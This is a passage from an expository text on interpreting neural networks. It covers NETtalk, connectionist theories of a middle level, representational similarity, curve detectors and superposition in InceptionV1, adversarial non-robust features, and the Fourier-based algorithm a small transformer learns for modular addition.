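It does less well on prediction. If vowels and consonants lie far apart in the hidden layer, NETtalk should rarely confuse them, and well-trained versions rarely did. A typical mistake was to swap the "th" of "thesis" for the "th" of "these". But similar sounds also have similar output codes, which would produce errors like this whatever the hidden layer looked like. We also can't use the tree to predict how NETtalk will pronounce the "a" in an unfamiliar word, because each of the 79 vectors is an average over all the cases in which a given letter got a given sound. Computing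 that average requires already knowing the sound, and it blurs together the contributions of the six surrounding letters, which distinguish the "a" in "gave" from the "a" in "have".

Sejnowski and Rosenberg report no intervention that tests the vowel and consonant groups. A relevant experiment would move the hidden activation vector for a vowel towards the consonant group and check whether the network then produced a consonant. They did damage the network, but they disturbed all the weights at random, which tests how much imprecision the network tolerates and doesn't test anything specific to vowels.

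Anyone who knows what a vowel is can understand the account, but nobody could use it to pronounce a word the way NETtalk does. It describes how the network has organized its knowledge of spelling, and explains very little about how the network applies that knowledge to a word.

### First theories of a middle level

NETtalk appeared when connectionism, the attempt to model the mind with networks of this sort, was spreading fast through psychology and philosophy. Its supporters needed to say what kind of explanation such networks offer. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, answered by distinguishing three levels. The conceptual level uses the concepts that people consciously apply to a task, such as the words "go" and "went" for someone forming past tenses. The neural level concerns real brain cells. Between them is a subconceptual level, whose elements are the activities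 of a network's units. For example, one network that learned past tenses represented "go" as a pattern over very many fine-grained features, including "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness".

Each familiar concept corresponds to a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many such patterns. From this Smolensky concluded that skills people exercise without consciously following rules can, for practical purposes, be described completely, formally and precisely only at the subconceptual level. In his view, conceptual descriptions of these skills will be incomplete, loose or only approximately true. He compared the conceptual and subconceptual levels to classical and quantum mechanics, since classical mechanics works well within limits that only quantum mechanics explains.

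NETtalk gives an idea of what he meant. "C is soft before e, i and y" is a conceptual description, and the network did learn to pronounce soft "c" perfectly on its thousand training words. But no part of the network has to contain that rule. If NETtalk slips up on some unusual new word, the rule offers no help in explaining why, and we have to go back to the units. (Smolensky expected conscious rule-following to be different, and to allow fairly precise conceptual descriptions.)

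Borrowing Smolensky's scheme raises a problem, because a model's units are a middle level for someone who studies brains but the bottom level for someone who studies NETtalk. Numerical understanding already provides an exact description in terms of units. Smolensky knew that more was needed, and listed finding principles behind the representations that hidden units learn among the main unsolved problems. His theory implies that a middle-level account of a network will usually be approximate, however good the researchers are. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, thought a level between symbols and neurons was plausible enough to explore. In *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism* (1987), he was even keener to explore the conjecture that the symbolic level can't stand on its own.

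The philosopher Paul Churchland went further and proposed that what an internal state means depends on its position in activation space relative to other states, so states with similar meanings lie close together. This would explain why people largely agree about which things are similar, and why some members of a category strike everyone as more typical than others. NETtalk's tree looks like a small example of this arrangement, since hard "c" and "k" end up side by side.

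Peter Gärdenfors proposed geometry as a level in its own right. In his "conceptual spaces", the dimensions are qualities such as hue and brightness, and a concept is a region of the space. Lieto, Chella and Frixione (2017), in *Conceptual Spaces for Cognitive Architectures*, defend this as an intermediate level between networks and symbols. They argue that symbols combine easily into complex thoughts but handle typicality badly, while networks are good at recognising and classifying things but have difficulty building complex representations out of simpler ones.

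Gärdenfors's dimensions, however, have meanings from the start, whereas most of NETtalk's 80 dimensions mean little on their own, so researchers have to find the meaningful directions. Räz uses the term "conceptual space" more loosely, for the whole set of concepts in a network's internal representation. He thinks that we may need to study such spaces to understand how single concepts form, and that there are few methods for doing so. He uses colour words as an example. Languages divide colours into different numbers of named regions, and Zaslavsky and colleagues found that these divisions are close to those predicted by a formula that trades accuracy against compression. Networks may make a similar trade-off in their hidden layers, though researchers dispute this.

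Marr wanted researchers to settle what a system computes and then find a procedure for it. The philosopher Andy Clark argued in 1990 that connectionism reverses this order, because people first build a network that does the task and then look for an account of what it is doing. That is a fair description of NETtalk and of most work on neural networks since.

### Two objections from psychology

Fodor and Pylyshyn criticized connectionism in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, published the same year as Smolensky's article. They observed that the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think related ones. Anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat, for example, can also think that the cat chased the dog. They explained this by supposing that thoughts, like sentences, have a structure whose parts can be put together in different ways. Networks, as connectionists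 described them, do not operate on structured expressions. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a network either lacks the structure and fails to explain thought, or has it and is merely one way of implementing an ordinary symbolic program, in which case the program provides the whole psychological explanation.

They also denied that Smolensky's level was new. They argued that units standing for small features are still representations, and that symbolic theorists had long analysed things into features, for instance in phonetics. NETtalk's output code, with its list of mouth positions, is one such analysis.

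Smolensky replied that a symbolic program can't be the real account of the network if it is only approximately true of it. He accepted that if exact conceptual descriptions turned out to exist, connectionism would be "mere implementation", and he would regard that as a defeat.

Such a defeat would still help anyone who wants to explain networks, because a network that exactly implements a symbolic program has a middle-level account, namely the program. Network A, for example, implements "at least one, but not both". A network that fails to explain human thought may also still be explainable itself, since Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument is about what minds must be like. NETtalk didn't need to be able to think that the cat chased the dog in order to read aloud. So their dilemma doesn't count against middle-level accounts, and the useful part of the dispute is the empirical question of how exact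 those accounts can be.

McCloskey (1991) made a different complaint in *Networks and Theories*, arguing that connectionist networks are neither theories nor simulations of theories, although they can help people develop theories. His argument resembles the charge of replacing one black box with another, since a network could pronounce words just as children do without anyone being able to explain how.

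Seidenberg answered in *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory* (1993) that connectionism also supplies a small set of principles that hold in many domains. Three candidates come from NETtalk, which forgot gradually when damaged, relearned quickly afterwards, and retained new words better when practice was spread out, all of which resembles human learning. But none of these principles explains how NETtalk pronounces "have", so McCloskey's point still holds for individual networks.

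### Comparing two networks

Jerry Fodor also attacked Churchland's theory, this time with Ernest Lepore. If the meaning of a state depends on its position among all the others, they argued, then two people's states can have the same meaning only if the two spaces are the same. But the spaces are the same only if their dimensions have the same meanings, so the theory still has to explain what sameness of meaning is. The same difficulty arises in explaining networks. If "vowel" names a region in one network's space, we need a reason to use the word for a region in another network with different weights and a different number of units.

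The three matching trees suggest that something in the networks can be compared, but people can only judge by eye whether two trees look alike. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, proposed a numerical measure of similarity. They present the same inputs to two networks, measure the distance between every pair of activation vectors within each network, and compute the correlation between the two lists of distances. The networks' dimensions need not match because each distance is measured within a single network.

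The two toy networks from the first section, which behave identically on the four listed inputs, show how this works. With four inputs there are six pairs:

| Pair of inputs | Distance in A's hidden layer | Distance in B's hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| neither on, only first on | 1 | 1 |
| neither on, only second on | 1 | 1 |
| neither on, both on | 1.41 | 0 |
| only first on, only second on | 0 | 1.41 |
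| only first on, both on | 1 | 1 |
| only second on, both on | 1 | 1 |

The correlation compares how far each distance lies from the average of its own list, which is about 0.90 in both columns:

```
r = Σ(a − 0.90)(b − 0.90) / √( Σ(a − 0.90)² · Σ(b − 0.90)² )
  ≈ −0.89 / 1.11
  ≈ −0.79
```

A value of 1 would mean that the two lists rise and fall together perfectly. Here the value is strongly negative, because A separates inputs that B groups together, and vice versa. The measure therefore shows a difference between A and B that isn't visible in their outputs.

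A copy of A could contain each hidden unit twice, with the weights leading to the output halved so that the behaviour stays the same. The copy would have four dimensions instead of two, and every distance would be 1.41 times as large, but the correlation between its distances and A's would be exactly 1. The comparison therefore works even when networks differ in their number of units or in scale.

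Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They supplied the samples in four codes, which they thought of as the sense organs of different species. Correlations between networks that used the same code were above 0.87, and those between networks that used different codes for the light measurements were still above 0.8. In a second experiment, the networks had from three to ten hidden units, and the average correlation between networks with the same code was 0.93.

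Part of this agreement must come from the shared colour labels, since any network that learns them has to place the reds close together and away from the blues. But the labels don't guarantee agreement. One of the codes numbered the samples in colour order, and in the second experiment networks that used it had a correlation of only about 0.3 with networks that used the light measurements. Laakso and Cottrell attributed this to shorter training. Whether two networks share a geometry can be measured case by case, which is enough to answer the claim that nobody could ever find out. The measurement relies on labelling each point by the input that produced it, and it gives a degree of similarity, whereas Fodor and Lepore had asked about sameness.

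*Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) introduced a close relative of this method for comparing brain activity with computer models, and neuroscientists now use it. Brown and Farivar argue in *The topology of representational geometry* that comparing distances pair by pair misses the overall shape of a space. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that some contradictory findings about brains and deep networks could come from treating similar scores as evidence of similar mechanisms.

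The toy network shows how that mistake can happen. Suppose we keep A's hidden units but replace its output unit with `step(h2 − 0.5)`. The new network comes on only when both inputs are on, so it does a different job from A. Yet its hidden layer is identical to A's, so the correlation with A is 1.

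## Image classifiers: curve detectors and patterns people cannot see

The analysis of NETtalk did not explain how the network used its knowledge to pronounce a word. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI began looking for that kind of explanation in a much larger network, InceptionV1, which Google researchers had published in 2014. InceptionV1 has roughly 10,000 hidden units and assigns a photograph to one of a thousand categories, about a hundred of which are dog breeds.

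InceptionV1 is a convolutional network. Each unit takes its input from a small patch of the layer below, and the network applies the unit with the same weights at every position in the image. A unit that responds to curves therefore responds to them anywhere in the image.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that a network's features, in many cases single units, usually have a meaning people can understand. They also proposed that anyone who knows what the units at both ends of a set of connections mean can work out an algorithm from the weights between them. They called both claims speculative, and the best evidence for them concerns ten units.

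### Ten units that respond to curves

The ten units are in an early layer called 3b. According to Olah and colleagues, each responds to curved lines and edges with a radius of around 60 pixels, and most strongly to a different orientation. InceptionV1 was trained to label images with words like "beagle", not to find curves.

One way to check the account is feature visualization, which starts with an image of random pixels and repeatedly uses gradients to adjust them, raising one unit's activation while the weights stay fixed. For the curve units, this always produced pictures of curves, even when the procedure also rewarded variety.

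Such pictures look nothing like photographs, so Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, also examined how one unit, number 379, responds to real photographs. Many of those that activated it most strongly showed clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, images with no curve, and curves facing the wrong way. The unit's activations differed clearly between the four groups. An analysis of which earlier units caused the response to each image also pointed to the curves in the images.

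Unit 379 is active only 11% of the time, though, and then usually weakly. Because strong responses are so rare, most of the images that Cammarata had labelled as curves would fall among the weak responses or non-responses. Cammarata and colleagues attributed this at least partly to labelling errors, and argued that strong responses matter more to the rest of the network. When they weighted each level of activation by its size as well as its frequency, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's total output. The remaining 45% came from other images, though many of them turned out to contain faint curves that Cammarata had missed.

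Drawings gave cleaner results, because the experimenters could control the radius and angle of each curve. The best drawings raised a unit's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average. Colour and brightness made little difference, and straight lines and sharp corners produced much weaker responses. When the experimenters rotated a photograph of a curve, one unit's response faded as the next unit's grew. But barely visible changes to a drawing could shift the activation by several standard deviations, which nobody would predict from the description "responds to curves of this orientation".

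### From lines to curves

So far this is evidence about what the units respond to. The weights show how they come to do so. Layer 3b gets its input from layer 3a, which already contains line detectors and cruder curve detectors. A connection between a unit in 3a and a unit in 3b is a grid of 5 × 5 weights, one for each position in the patch. In outline, the grid from an early curve detector to a later one with the same orientation looks like this, where + is a positive weight and · is a weight that is zero or slightly negative:

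```
·  +  +  +  ·
+  ·  ·  ·  +
+  ·  ·  ·  +
·  ·  ·  ·  ·
·  ·  ·  ·  ·
```

The positive weights form a curve. The later unit adds up evidence for a short piece of curve at each point along a longer one. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path, so a curve that bends the wrong way suppresses the unit. The weight pattern rotates with the unit's orientation, so one description covers all ten units. The next layer combines the curve units into detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes.

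Olah's group then rebuilt the circuit by hand. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah describes a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of units over five layers, ending in curve detectors. In this "clean room" exercise, the programmer worked from an understanding of the algorithm instead of copying the original weights. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested the handmade and original units on drawn curves and found that both responded similarly across a range of radii and orientations.

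This is about as good as middle-level accounts have got. It passes the test of brevity, because a few sentences describe what the circuit's some 50,000 weights do. It also passes an unusually demanding test of intelligibility, because somebody understood it well enough to build a working copy of the circuit. It predicts responses to new photographs and drawings, but not the sensitivity to tiny changes. It also leaves out many small weights whose role Olah and colleagues say they don't understand.

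Building a copy is a test similar to intervening on the original network, but the group also edited other circuits in InceptionV1 directly. The network has separate units for dog heads that face left and right, and each pathway suppresses the other before a later unit combines them. When Olah removed a unit that detects a right-facing head with a neck, the network misclassified animals specifically when they faced right, as this account of the circuit implies.

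Cammarata and colleagues expected to need a week to understand the ten units but spent months on them, although they thought the basic function of most groups of units was clear at a glance. By 2020 the group believed it understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 units quite well, including around 80% of those in the early layers. But Olah told his audience that no one understood any non-trivial network as a whole.

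### Units that respond to unrelated things

Many units in InceptionV1 have more than one meaning. One responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. No subtle shared property explains this, since feature visualization produces whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships, and nobody can work out the algorithm from it.

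The network forms such units even when it can tell the things they respond to apart. One layer contains a unit that detects only cars, by responding to wheels at the bottom of its patch and windows at the top. The next layer spreads the information about cars over several units that respond mainly to dogs. Olah and colleagues suggested that this lets a network represent more features than it has units, an idea called superposition.

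Even the ten curve units show signs of it. Their orientations leave gaps, and other units in the layer respond to curves in two very different orientations. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) analyzed the same network with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activation vectors as sums of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Some entries behaved like curve detectors for the missing orientations. One of the double-curve units split mainly into two single-curve entries and a leftover double-curve entry. The leftover entry shrank when Gorton trained the autoencoder to use fewer entries at a time, so it may have been an error of the method.

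Gorton presents these as chosen examples and doesn't claim to have shown a general trend. But they suggest that the account of the curve detectors was roughly right about the computation and wrong about its parts. There are more curve features than curve units, so a researcher who looks only at single units will miss some of the features.

### Matching units to a list of concepts

Months of work on ten units is not a practical way to study a whole network. Bau and colleagues (2017) automated the job with a method called Network Dissection. They assembled a collection of images in which people had labelled each pixel with the colour, material, object and so on that it belonged to, nearly 1,200 concepts in all. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, describes how the method uses these labels. For each unit, it sets a threshold so high that the unit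 exceeds it only half a percent of the time, and marks the image regions where this happens. It then compares those regions with the labelled regions for each concept, over all the images:

`match = pixels in both regions / pixels in either region`

The unit gets the name of the concept with the highest match, provided the match is above 0.04. This is a low threshold. If a unit's regions and the regions labelled "lamp" each cover 100 pixels and share only 8, the match is 8/192, or about 0.042, so the unit counts as a lamp detector.

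Even so, the method found units that matched aeroplanes, chairs and other objects in networks trained only with scene labels, such as "airfield" or "dining room". López-Rubio, in *Throwing light on black boxes*, concludes that such categories are present in the images themselves and do not depend on human language or labels. He also cites the experiments in which switching units on or off controlled whether trees appeared in generated pictures. The networks adjusted the surroundings to suit an inserted object, and attempts to insert a door in the middle of the sky often failed. This is evidence that the networks store something about where objects belong as well as what they look like. But López-Rubio grants that networks with other layouts learn the same tasks without developing units for whole objects.

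A search that starts from a list of human concepts can find only those concepts. Räz compares this problem to an old objection in the philosophy of science, that the best explanation among those we have thought of may still be a bad one. In InceptionV1, for example, some early units respond when one side of their patch of the image contains fine detail and the other side is smooth. They probably help to find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. The OpenAI group had no word for this property before they studied the units, so they called them high-low frequency detectors. If they had worked from a list drawn up beforehand, they would have left the units unnamed or named them after whatever object most often has a blurred background.

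The method also treats single units as special. Bau and colleagues rotated a layer's activation space so that each new axis was a mixture of the old units. Far fewer of the new axes matched a concept, even though the rotated layer contains exactly the same information and the next layer's weights can undo the rotation. Single units are therefore not an arbitrary choice, but we still learn little from the count of named units about features that lie along other directions. And since the method uses only the strongest responses, it doesn't help explain the weak ones that Cammarata had so much trouble with.

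### Can people use the pictures?

Many accounts of units rest on feature visualizations, so their reliability matters. Räz points out that the procedure needs extra constraints to produce natural-looking pictures, and that it may find a picture that is only locally optimal. Geirhos and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Trust Your Eyes*, found a more serious problem. They gave a classifier extra units that could tell photographs from the artificial images that arise during visualization. The classifier still worked as before on photographs, but during visualization the extra units made the procedure produce a picture the experimenters had chosen, which was unrelated to what the unit being visualized normally does.

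An ordinary network contains no such trick, but Geirhos and colleagues also found that ordinary networks process visualizations differently from photographs through much of their depth. A visualization shows what would activate a unit very strongly, but the unit may respond to an ordinary photograph for a different reason. Unlike an account based on a visualization alone, the account of the curve detectors withstands this objection because it also rests on photographs, drawings and weights.

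Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) tested whether people learn anything from such pictures. They showed people images that activated a unit of InceptionV1 very strongly or very weakly, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it more. People who had seen artificial visualizations were right 82% of the time, and people who had seen photographs were right 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ordinary people can evidently learn what many units respond to, and they learn it better from photographs than from artificial visualizations.

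That task was easy because the two photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's activation. Later in 2021, Zimmermann and colleagues made a harder task that came closer to an intervention. They made two versions of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and asked people which version would activate the unit more. People who understood what caused the unit to respond should have been able to tell which square would reduce its activation more.

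| What people saw beforehand | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No images | 60% |
| Feature visualizations | 68% |
| Photographs and other alternatives | 66% to 67% |

People scored 60% without the visualizations, presumably because covering the main object is usually a good guess. With them, they scored eight percentage points higher. So a person can have a good general idea of what a unit responds to and still be poor at predicting the effect of a specific change.

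Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used a version of the easier task to test whether better classifiers are easier to understand. They collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units from nine models. None of the newer models had units easier to interpret than those of InceptionV1, which was by then almost a decade old, and some were worse. Making models larger or training them on more images didn't help either. This weakens any argument that generalizes from InceptionV1 to other image classifiers. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in several other networks, but they described that evidence as anecdotal, and a curve detector is an unusually simple feature.

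### Learning from labels that look wrong

Changes to a picture that people cannot see can make a classifier mislabel it. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of these changes involve patterns that really do help to classify photographs, rather than exploiting a defect in the classifier.

1. Train a classifier in the normal way, on photographs with correct labels.
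2. Take one of the training photographs, say of a dog, and pick a new label at random, say "cat".
3. Adjust the pixels by gradient descent until the classifier outputs "cat", while keeping the total change below a small limit. To a person, the picture still shows a dog.
4. Store the picture with the label "cat", and do the same for all the other photographs.
5. Train a second classifier from scratch on the altered pictures and their new labels only.
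6. Test the second classifier on ordinary, unaltered photographs with correct labels.

The labels in step 5 look random to a person, who could not learn from them what a cat looks like. But the second classifier got 63% of the test photographs right on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten categories. Guessing would give 10%, and ordinary training gave 95%. On a simplified version of the images used to train InceptionV1, the second classifier scored 88%, compared with 97% for ordinary training.

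Because the small changes might have contained faint traces of visible features, such as a hint of a cat's ear, Ilyas and colleagues ran a second version in which the new label was always the next category on the list. Every picture of a dog, for example, was labelled "frog". Learning from the visible content would now lower a classifier's score, because it would call real dogs frogs in the test. The classifier still got 44% right on CIFAR-10 and 64% on the other set.

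An invented example shows how a pattern people cannot see can still be useful. Let y be 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and suppose that each of 1,000 pixels has a brightness of 0.05·y plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of a single pixel is right only 52% of the time. Averaging all 1,000 pixels reduces the noise to a standard deviation of about 0.032, so the sign of the average is right about 94% of the time. Nobody would see the pattern, but a weighted sum could detect it easily. If every pixel is then shifted by 0.1 against the correct answer, which is a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, the expected average moves from 0.05·y to −0.05·y, and its sign is wrong about 94% of the time.

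Ilyas and colleagues' definitions fit this case. A feature f is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still does so after the most damaging small change δ:

```
useful:  average of y · f(x)  >  0
robust:  average of [ lowest y · f(x + δ) over all allowed δ ]  >  0
```

The average brightness is useful but not robust. They call such features non-robust.

Critics replied that this can't be the whole explanation. Nakkiran (2019) constructed small changes that fool a classifier just as well but teach a second classifier nothing, so some of these vulnerabilities are defects. Others described the experiment as an indirect way of passing on what the first classifier had learned. That seems right, but what it passed on worked on ordinary photographs, so the patterns must occur in those photographs too.

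### Regularities, artefacts and stand-ins for concepts

The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) accepted that such patterns may be predictive. They might be real properties of cats that people can't see, or they might be artefacts of how a deep network processes an image, much as a flare in a photograph is an artefact of the lens. Their predictive value doesn't settle the question, because artefacts can be predictive too. For example, the pitch of a siren drops as an ambulance goes past, although the siren itself hasn't changed. The drop depends on the listener's position, but it is still a reliable sign that the ambulance is moving away.

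In principle, we could test this by varying how the images are made. When the camera and file format change, the pattern in the invented example's 1,000 pixels should persist if it comes from the texture of fur, and disappear if it comes from how one website compresses its pictures of cats. The difference matters a lot to a biologist who wants to learn about cats, but an explanation of the classifier has to include the pattern either way, because the classifier uses it.

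Boge doubts that present networks have concepts in the full sense, because people can connect a concept with any number of others and revise it as they learn. For example, someone with the concept of a dog can infer that the animal may obey the command "sit". He proposes that networks instead develop functional concept proxies, a term that covers features whether or not people can see them. A part of a network is such a proxy, relative to a set of tasks, if it plays the same causal role as a concept would in those tasks, but not in at least one task outside the set.

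The definition is permissive. Boge accepts that an automatic door has a proxy for "person", and says the door differs from a deep network because its designers put the proxy there. The reference to a set of tasks is still useful, because it replaces the question of whether a unit "really" detects dog heads with one that experimenters can answer, namely where the label works and where it fails.

A network could also have proxies for which people have no concept. Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the questioner's posture. Researchers use his name for networks that succeed by relying on something irrelevant. Boge worries about the opposite case, which he calls the Actually Smart Hans Problem, where a network succeeds because it has found a real regularity that people cannot yet identify. His example is AlphaFold2, a network that predicts the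 shapes of proteins. In a 2020 competition it matched the accuracy of laboratory measurements in two thirds of the test cases, but its predictions did not directly show biologists how a protein's sequence determines its shape.

How serious this is depends on whether people can learn the missing concept. They did with high-low frequency detectors, which Olah and colleagues found puzzling at first and simple in retrospect. Researchers have since taught chess players new concepts taken from a chess network. But people may not be able to learn a pattern spread thinly over a thousand pixels. We can give it a name and a formula, but knowing the formula wouldn't let anyone look at a photograph and predict what the classifier will do with it.

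### From ten units to a whole classifier

Recent work on vision models has mostly made researchers more careful about using what a unit responds to as an explanation of the network. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that the study of image classifiers has repeated the history of neuroscience, where researchers first found cells that respond to faces and then had to work out what those cells explain. They cite evidence from 2018 and 2026 that how selectively a unit responds is a poor guide to how much it matters for the network's task. A highly selective unit may contribute far less than one that responds to many different things.

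Interventions can also mislead. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment in which briefly silencing a brain region in zebra finches stopped them singing at once, yet the birds recovered after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had disrupted downstream regions. Removing a unit from a network likewise shows how the rest of the network reacts to its loss, which may differ from what the unit contributes. Hu and colleagues recommend stating beforehand what operation a part performs, then checking which later quantities change and which don't. Curve detectors suit this approach because their weights specify the operation.

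For a whole classifier, keeping the explanation short is the harder test. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* reports how much of a network researchers can prune while preserving what it does for one category. The pruned networks, or circuits, needed a median of 5% of the connections to reach 85% of the full network's score on a measure of how well a circuit can replace the original. With a median of 13% remaining, the score peaked at nearly twice that of the full network, perhaps because pruning removes pathways that interfere with each other. Circuits for different categories shared from less than 1% to more than 99% of their connections.

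Five percent of a network with seven million weights is 350,000 weights, so a circuit of this kind is smaller than the full network but still needs to be explained. The curve circuit had 50,000 weights, but it could be described briefly because the same pattern recurred at every orientation. Dog breeds have no such symmetry, so an account of how InceptionV1 distinguishes a beagle from a basset hound would have to identify which of the 350,000 weights follow a rule and which only store detail. It would also have to cover any non-robust features the network uses. Otherwise, the account would wrongly predict the network's output on pictures that look to us exactly like the ones it gets right.

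## A small network that learned modular addition

Researchers who want to explain a whole network often train a small one to do arithmetic, which requires storing much less detail than telling beagles from basset hounds. The usual task is modular addition, in which you add two numbers and start again from 0 whenever you reach p. On a clock face with 0 in place of 12, for example, p is 12, and 7 + 8 is 3.

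*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains a network that does modular addition with p = 113. The network is a small transformer, the design behind today's language models, with one attention layer and one layer of 512 hidden units. Its input is a, b and an equals sign. It first turns each number into its own vector of 128 values, and it outputs a score for each of the 113 possible answers. The layer sizes imply about 226,000 weights.

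There are 12,769 possible sums, and Nanda and colleagues used 30% of them for training. After about 1,400 passes through these, the network had memorised them, but it continued to do poorly on the others until around pass 10,000, when it started getting nearly all of them right. Researchers call this delayed, sudden improvement "grokking".

### From numbers to angles

The network places each number on a circle. For a whole number k, called the frequency, the number a goes to the angle 2πka/p:

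`a → (cos(2πka/p), sin(2πka/p))`

With p = 12 and k = 1, this is the ordinary clock face. With k = 5, the numbers sit on the same face in a different order, because adding one moves the hand five hours.

The network then adds the two angles. If A and B are the angles for a and b, the formulas are the ones from school trigonometry:

```
cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B
sin(A + B) = sin A · cos B + cos A · sin B
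```

These require multiplying one input by another. A weighted sum can't do that, but attention can, because it multiplies the information from each token by a weight that depends on the tokens. The network has four attention computations, called heads, that run side by side. Nanda and colleagues concluded that two of them produce such products, and that the attention layer and the hidden units together compute the combined angle.

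Finally, the network compares the combined angle with the angle of every candidate answer c and adds up the results over several frequencies:

`score(c) = Σ over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)`

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns, so every frequency gives the right answer the highest possible score. (In the real network, some frequencies count for more than others.) Here are the scores for 7 + 8 on the clock:

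| Candidate answer | k = 1 | k = 5 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 or 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 or 7 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 10 or 8 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer scores only 0.13 higher than the next-best answers, so a small error elsewhere in the network could change the result. With both frequencies, it scores 1 higher. Combining frequencies helps in the real network in the same way. An answer that is wrong by 8 gets an almost perfect score of 0.998 at frequency 14, but −0.990 at frequency 35.

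### Evidence from the weights and from interventions

A Fourier transform breaks any list of 113 values into a constant and waves of 56 different frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues applied it to the vectors for the numbers 0 to 112, only six frequencies had more than a negligible amplitude. The later layers used five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

The weights from the hidden units to the scores pick out ten directions in activation space, one cosine and one sine for each of the five frequencies. The cosine or sine of the combined angle explains between 93% and 98% of the variation in the activations along each direction. The network produces 113 scores for each pair of inputs, or about 1.4 million in total. The formula above, with one adjustable strength per frequency, explains 95% of the variation in these scores.

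As with network A's hidden layer in the first section, a pattern that can be read off a network may play no part in its procedure. Nanda and colleagues therefore changed the network and measured its error:

| Change | Effect on the error |
|---|---|
| Replace 433 of the 512 hidden units with formulas for waves of a single frequency | Rises by 3%, accuracy unchanged |
| Remove any one of the five frequencies from the scores | Rises significantly |
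| Remove everything except the five frequencies from the scores | Falls by 70% |
| Keep only the ten directions in the hidden layer | Falls by 50% |
| Remove the ten directions from the hidden layer | Becomes worse than giving every answer an equal chance |

Removing the parts that the account leaves out improves the network's performance, so those parts are probably mostly noise. Four more networks with different random starting weights gave similar results, though each used three or four frequencies, mostly different ones.

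So the account passes the test of intervention, and a formula with five frequencies and five strengths is far shorter than 226,000 weights. Prediction is a less demanding test here than it was for the image classifiers, because anyone can run all 12,769 sums. The superficial description, "it adds modulo 113", predicts nearly every answer and is shorter still, but it can't predict which changes to the network will ruin its performance and which will improve it.

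It also cannot explain why the network suddenly improved on unseen sums during training. Nanda and colleagues went back to saved copies of the network from earlier in training, kept only the five frequencies in the scores, and measured the error again. This error began to fall thousands of passes before the network improved on unseen sums. The procedure was forming gradually between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while memorised answers still interfered with it. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, a training rule that steadily shrinks the weights removed most of what the network had memorised. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes grokking as the setting where researchers have most fully shown how an explanation can account for a sudden change in training.

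*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) gives a more extreme example, from simpler networks without attention. Many of the training sums had wrong answers, and after training the networks got only 0.40% of sums right. Idealised networks built from the angles in their weights got 95.8% right. The original networks' weights looked more like square waves, which jump between two values, than like smooth cosines, so the cosine formula is a simplification, though the rule for adding angles still holds.

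The account doesn't specify which frequencies a network will learn. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes how frequencies compete within each hidden unit, with the winner depending on the random starting weights. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that such work describes the weights as waves from the outset, and so doesn't explain why gradient descent produces waves.

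### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called the procedure described above the "clock" and argued that a small change in the network's design leads to a different procedure. They trained two kinds of small transformer with p = 59, one of which had ordinary attention. In the other, attention always gave both numbers the same weight, so it could average their points on the circle but not multiply them.

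The average of two points on a clock face is the midpoint between them. For 7 and 8, the midpoint is near the edge, in the direction of 7.5. For 1 and 2, it is on the opposite side, in the direction of 1.5. Both pairs add up to 3 on the clock, where 7 + 8 = 15 is the same as 3. The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre, and the lines for different answers divide the face into slices like a pizza. To get the answer, the network doubles the direction of the midpoint. Doubling 1.5 gives 3, and doubling 7.5 gives 15, which is the same position.

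The midpoint's distance from the centre depends on how far apart the two numbers are, and it scales the score:

`score(c) = Σ over k of |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)`

For 7 + 8 with p = 12 and k = 1, the extra factor is 0.97. For 7 + 1 it is zero, because 7 and 1 are opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre of the face. The centre is also the midpoint of 8 and 2 and of 9 and 3, so a network with only this circle couldn't distinguish these sums, even though their answers differ. Adding a circle with k = 2 would help, because 7 and 1 land on the same spot there and the factor is 1. With p = 59 no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite numbers still give a weak signal.

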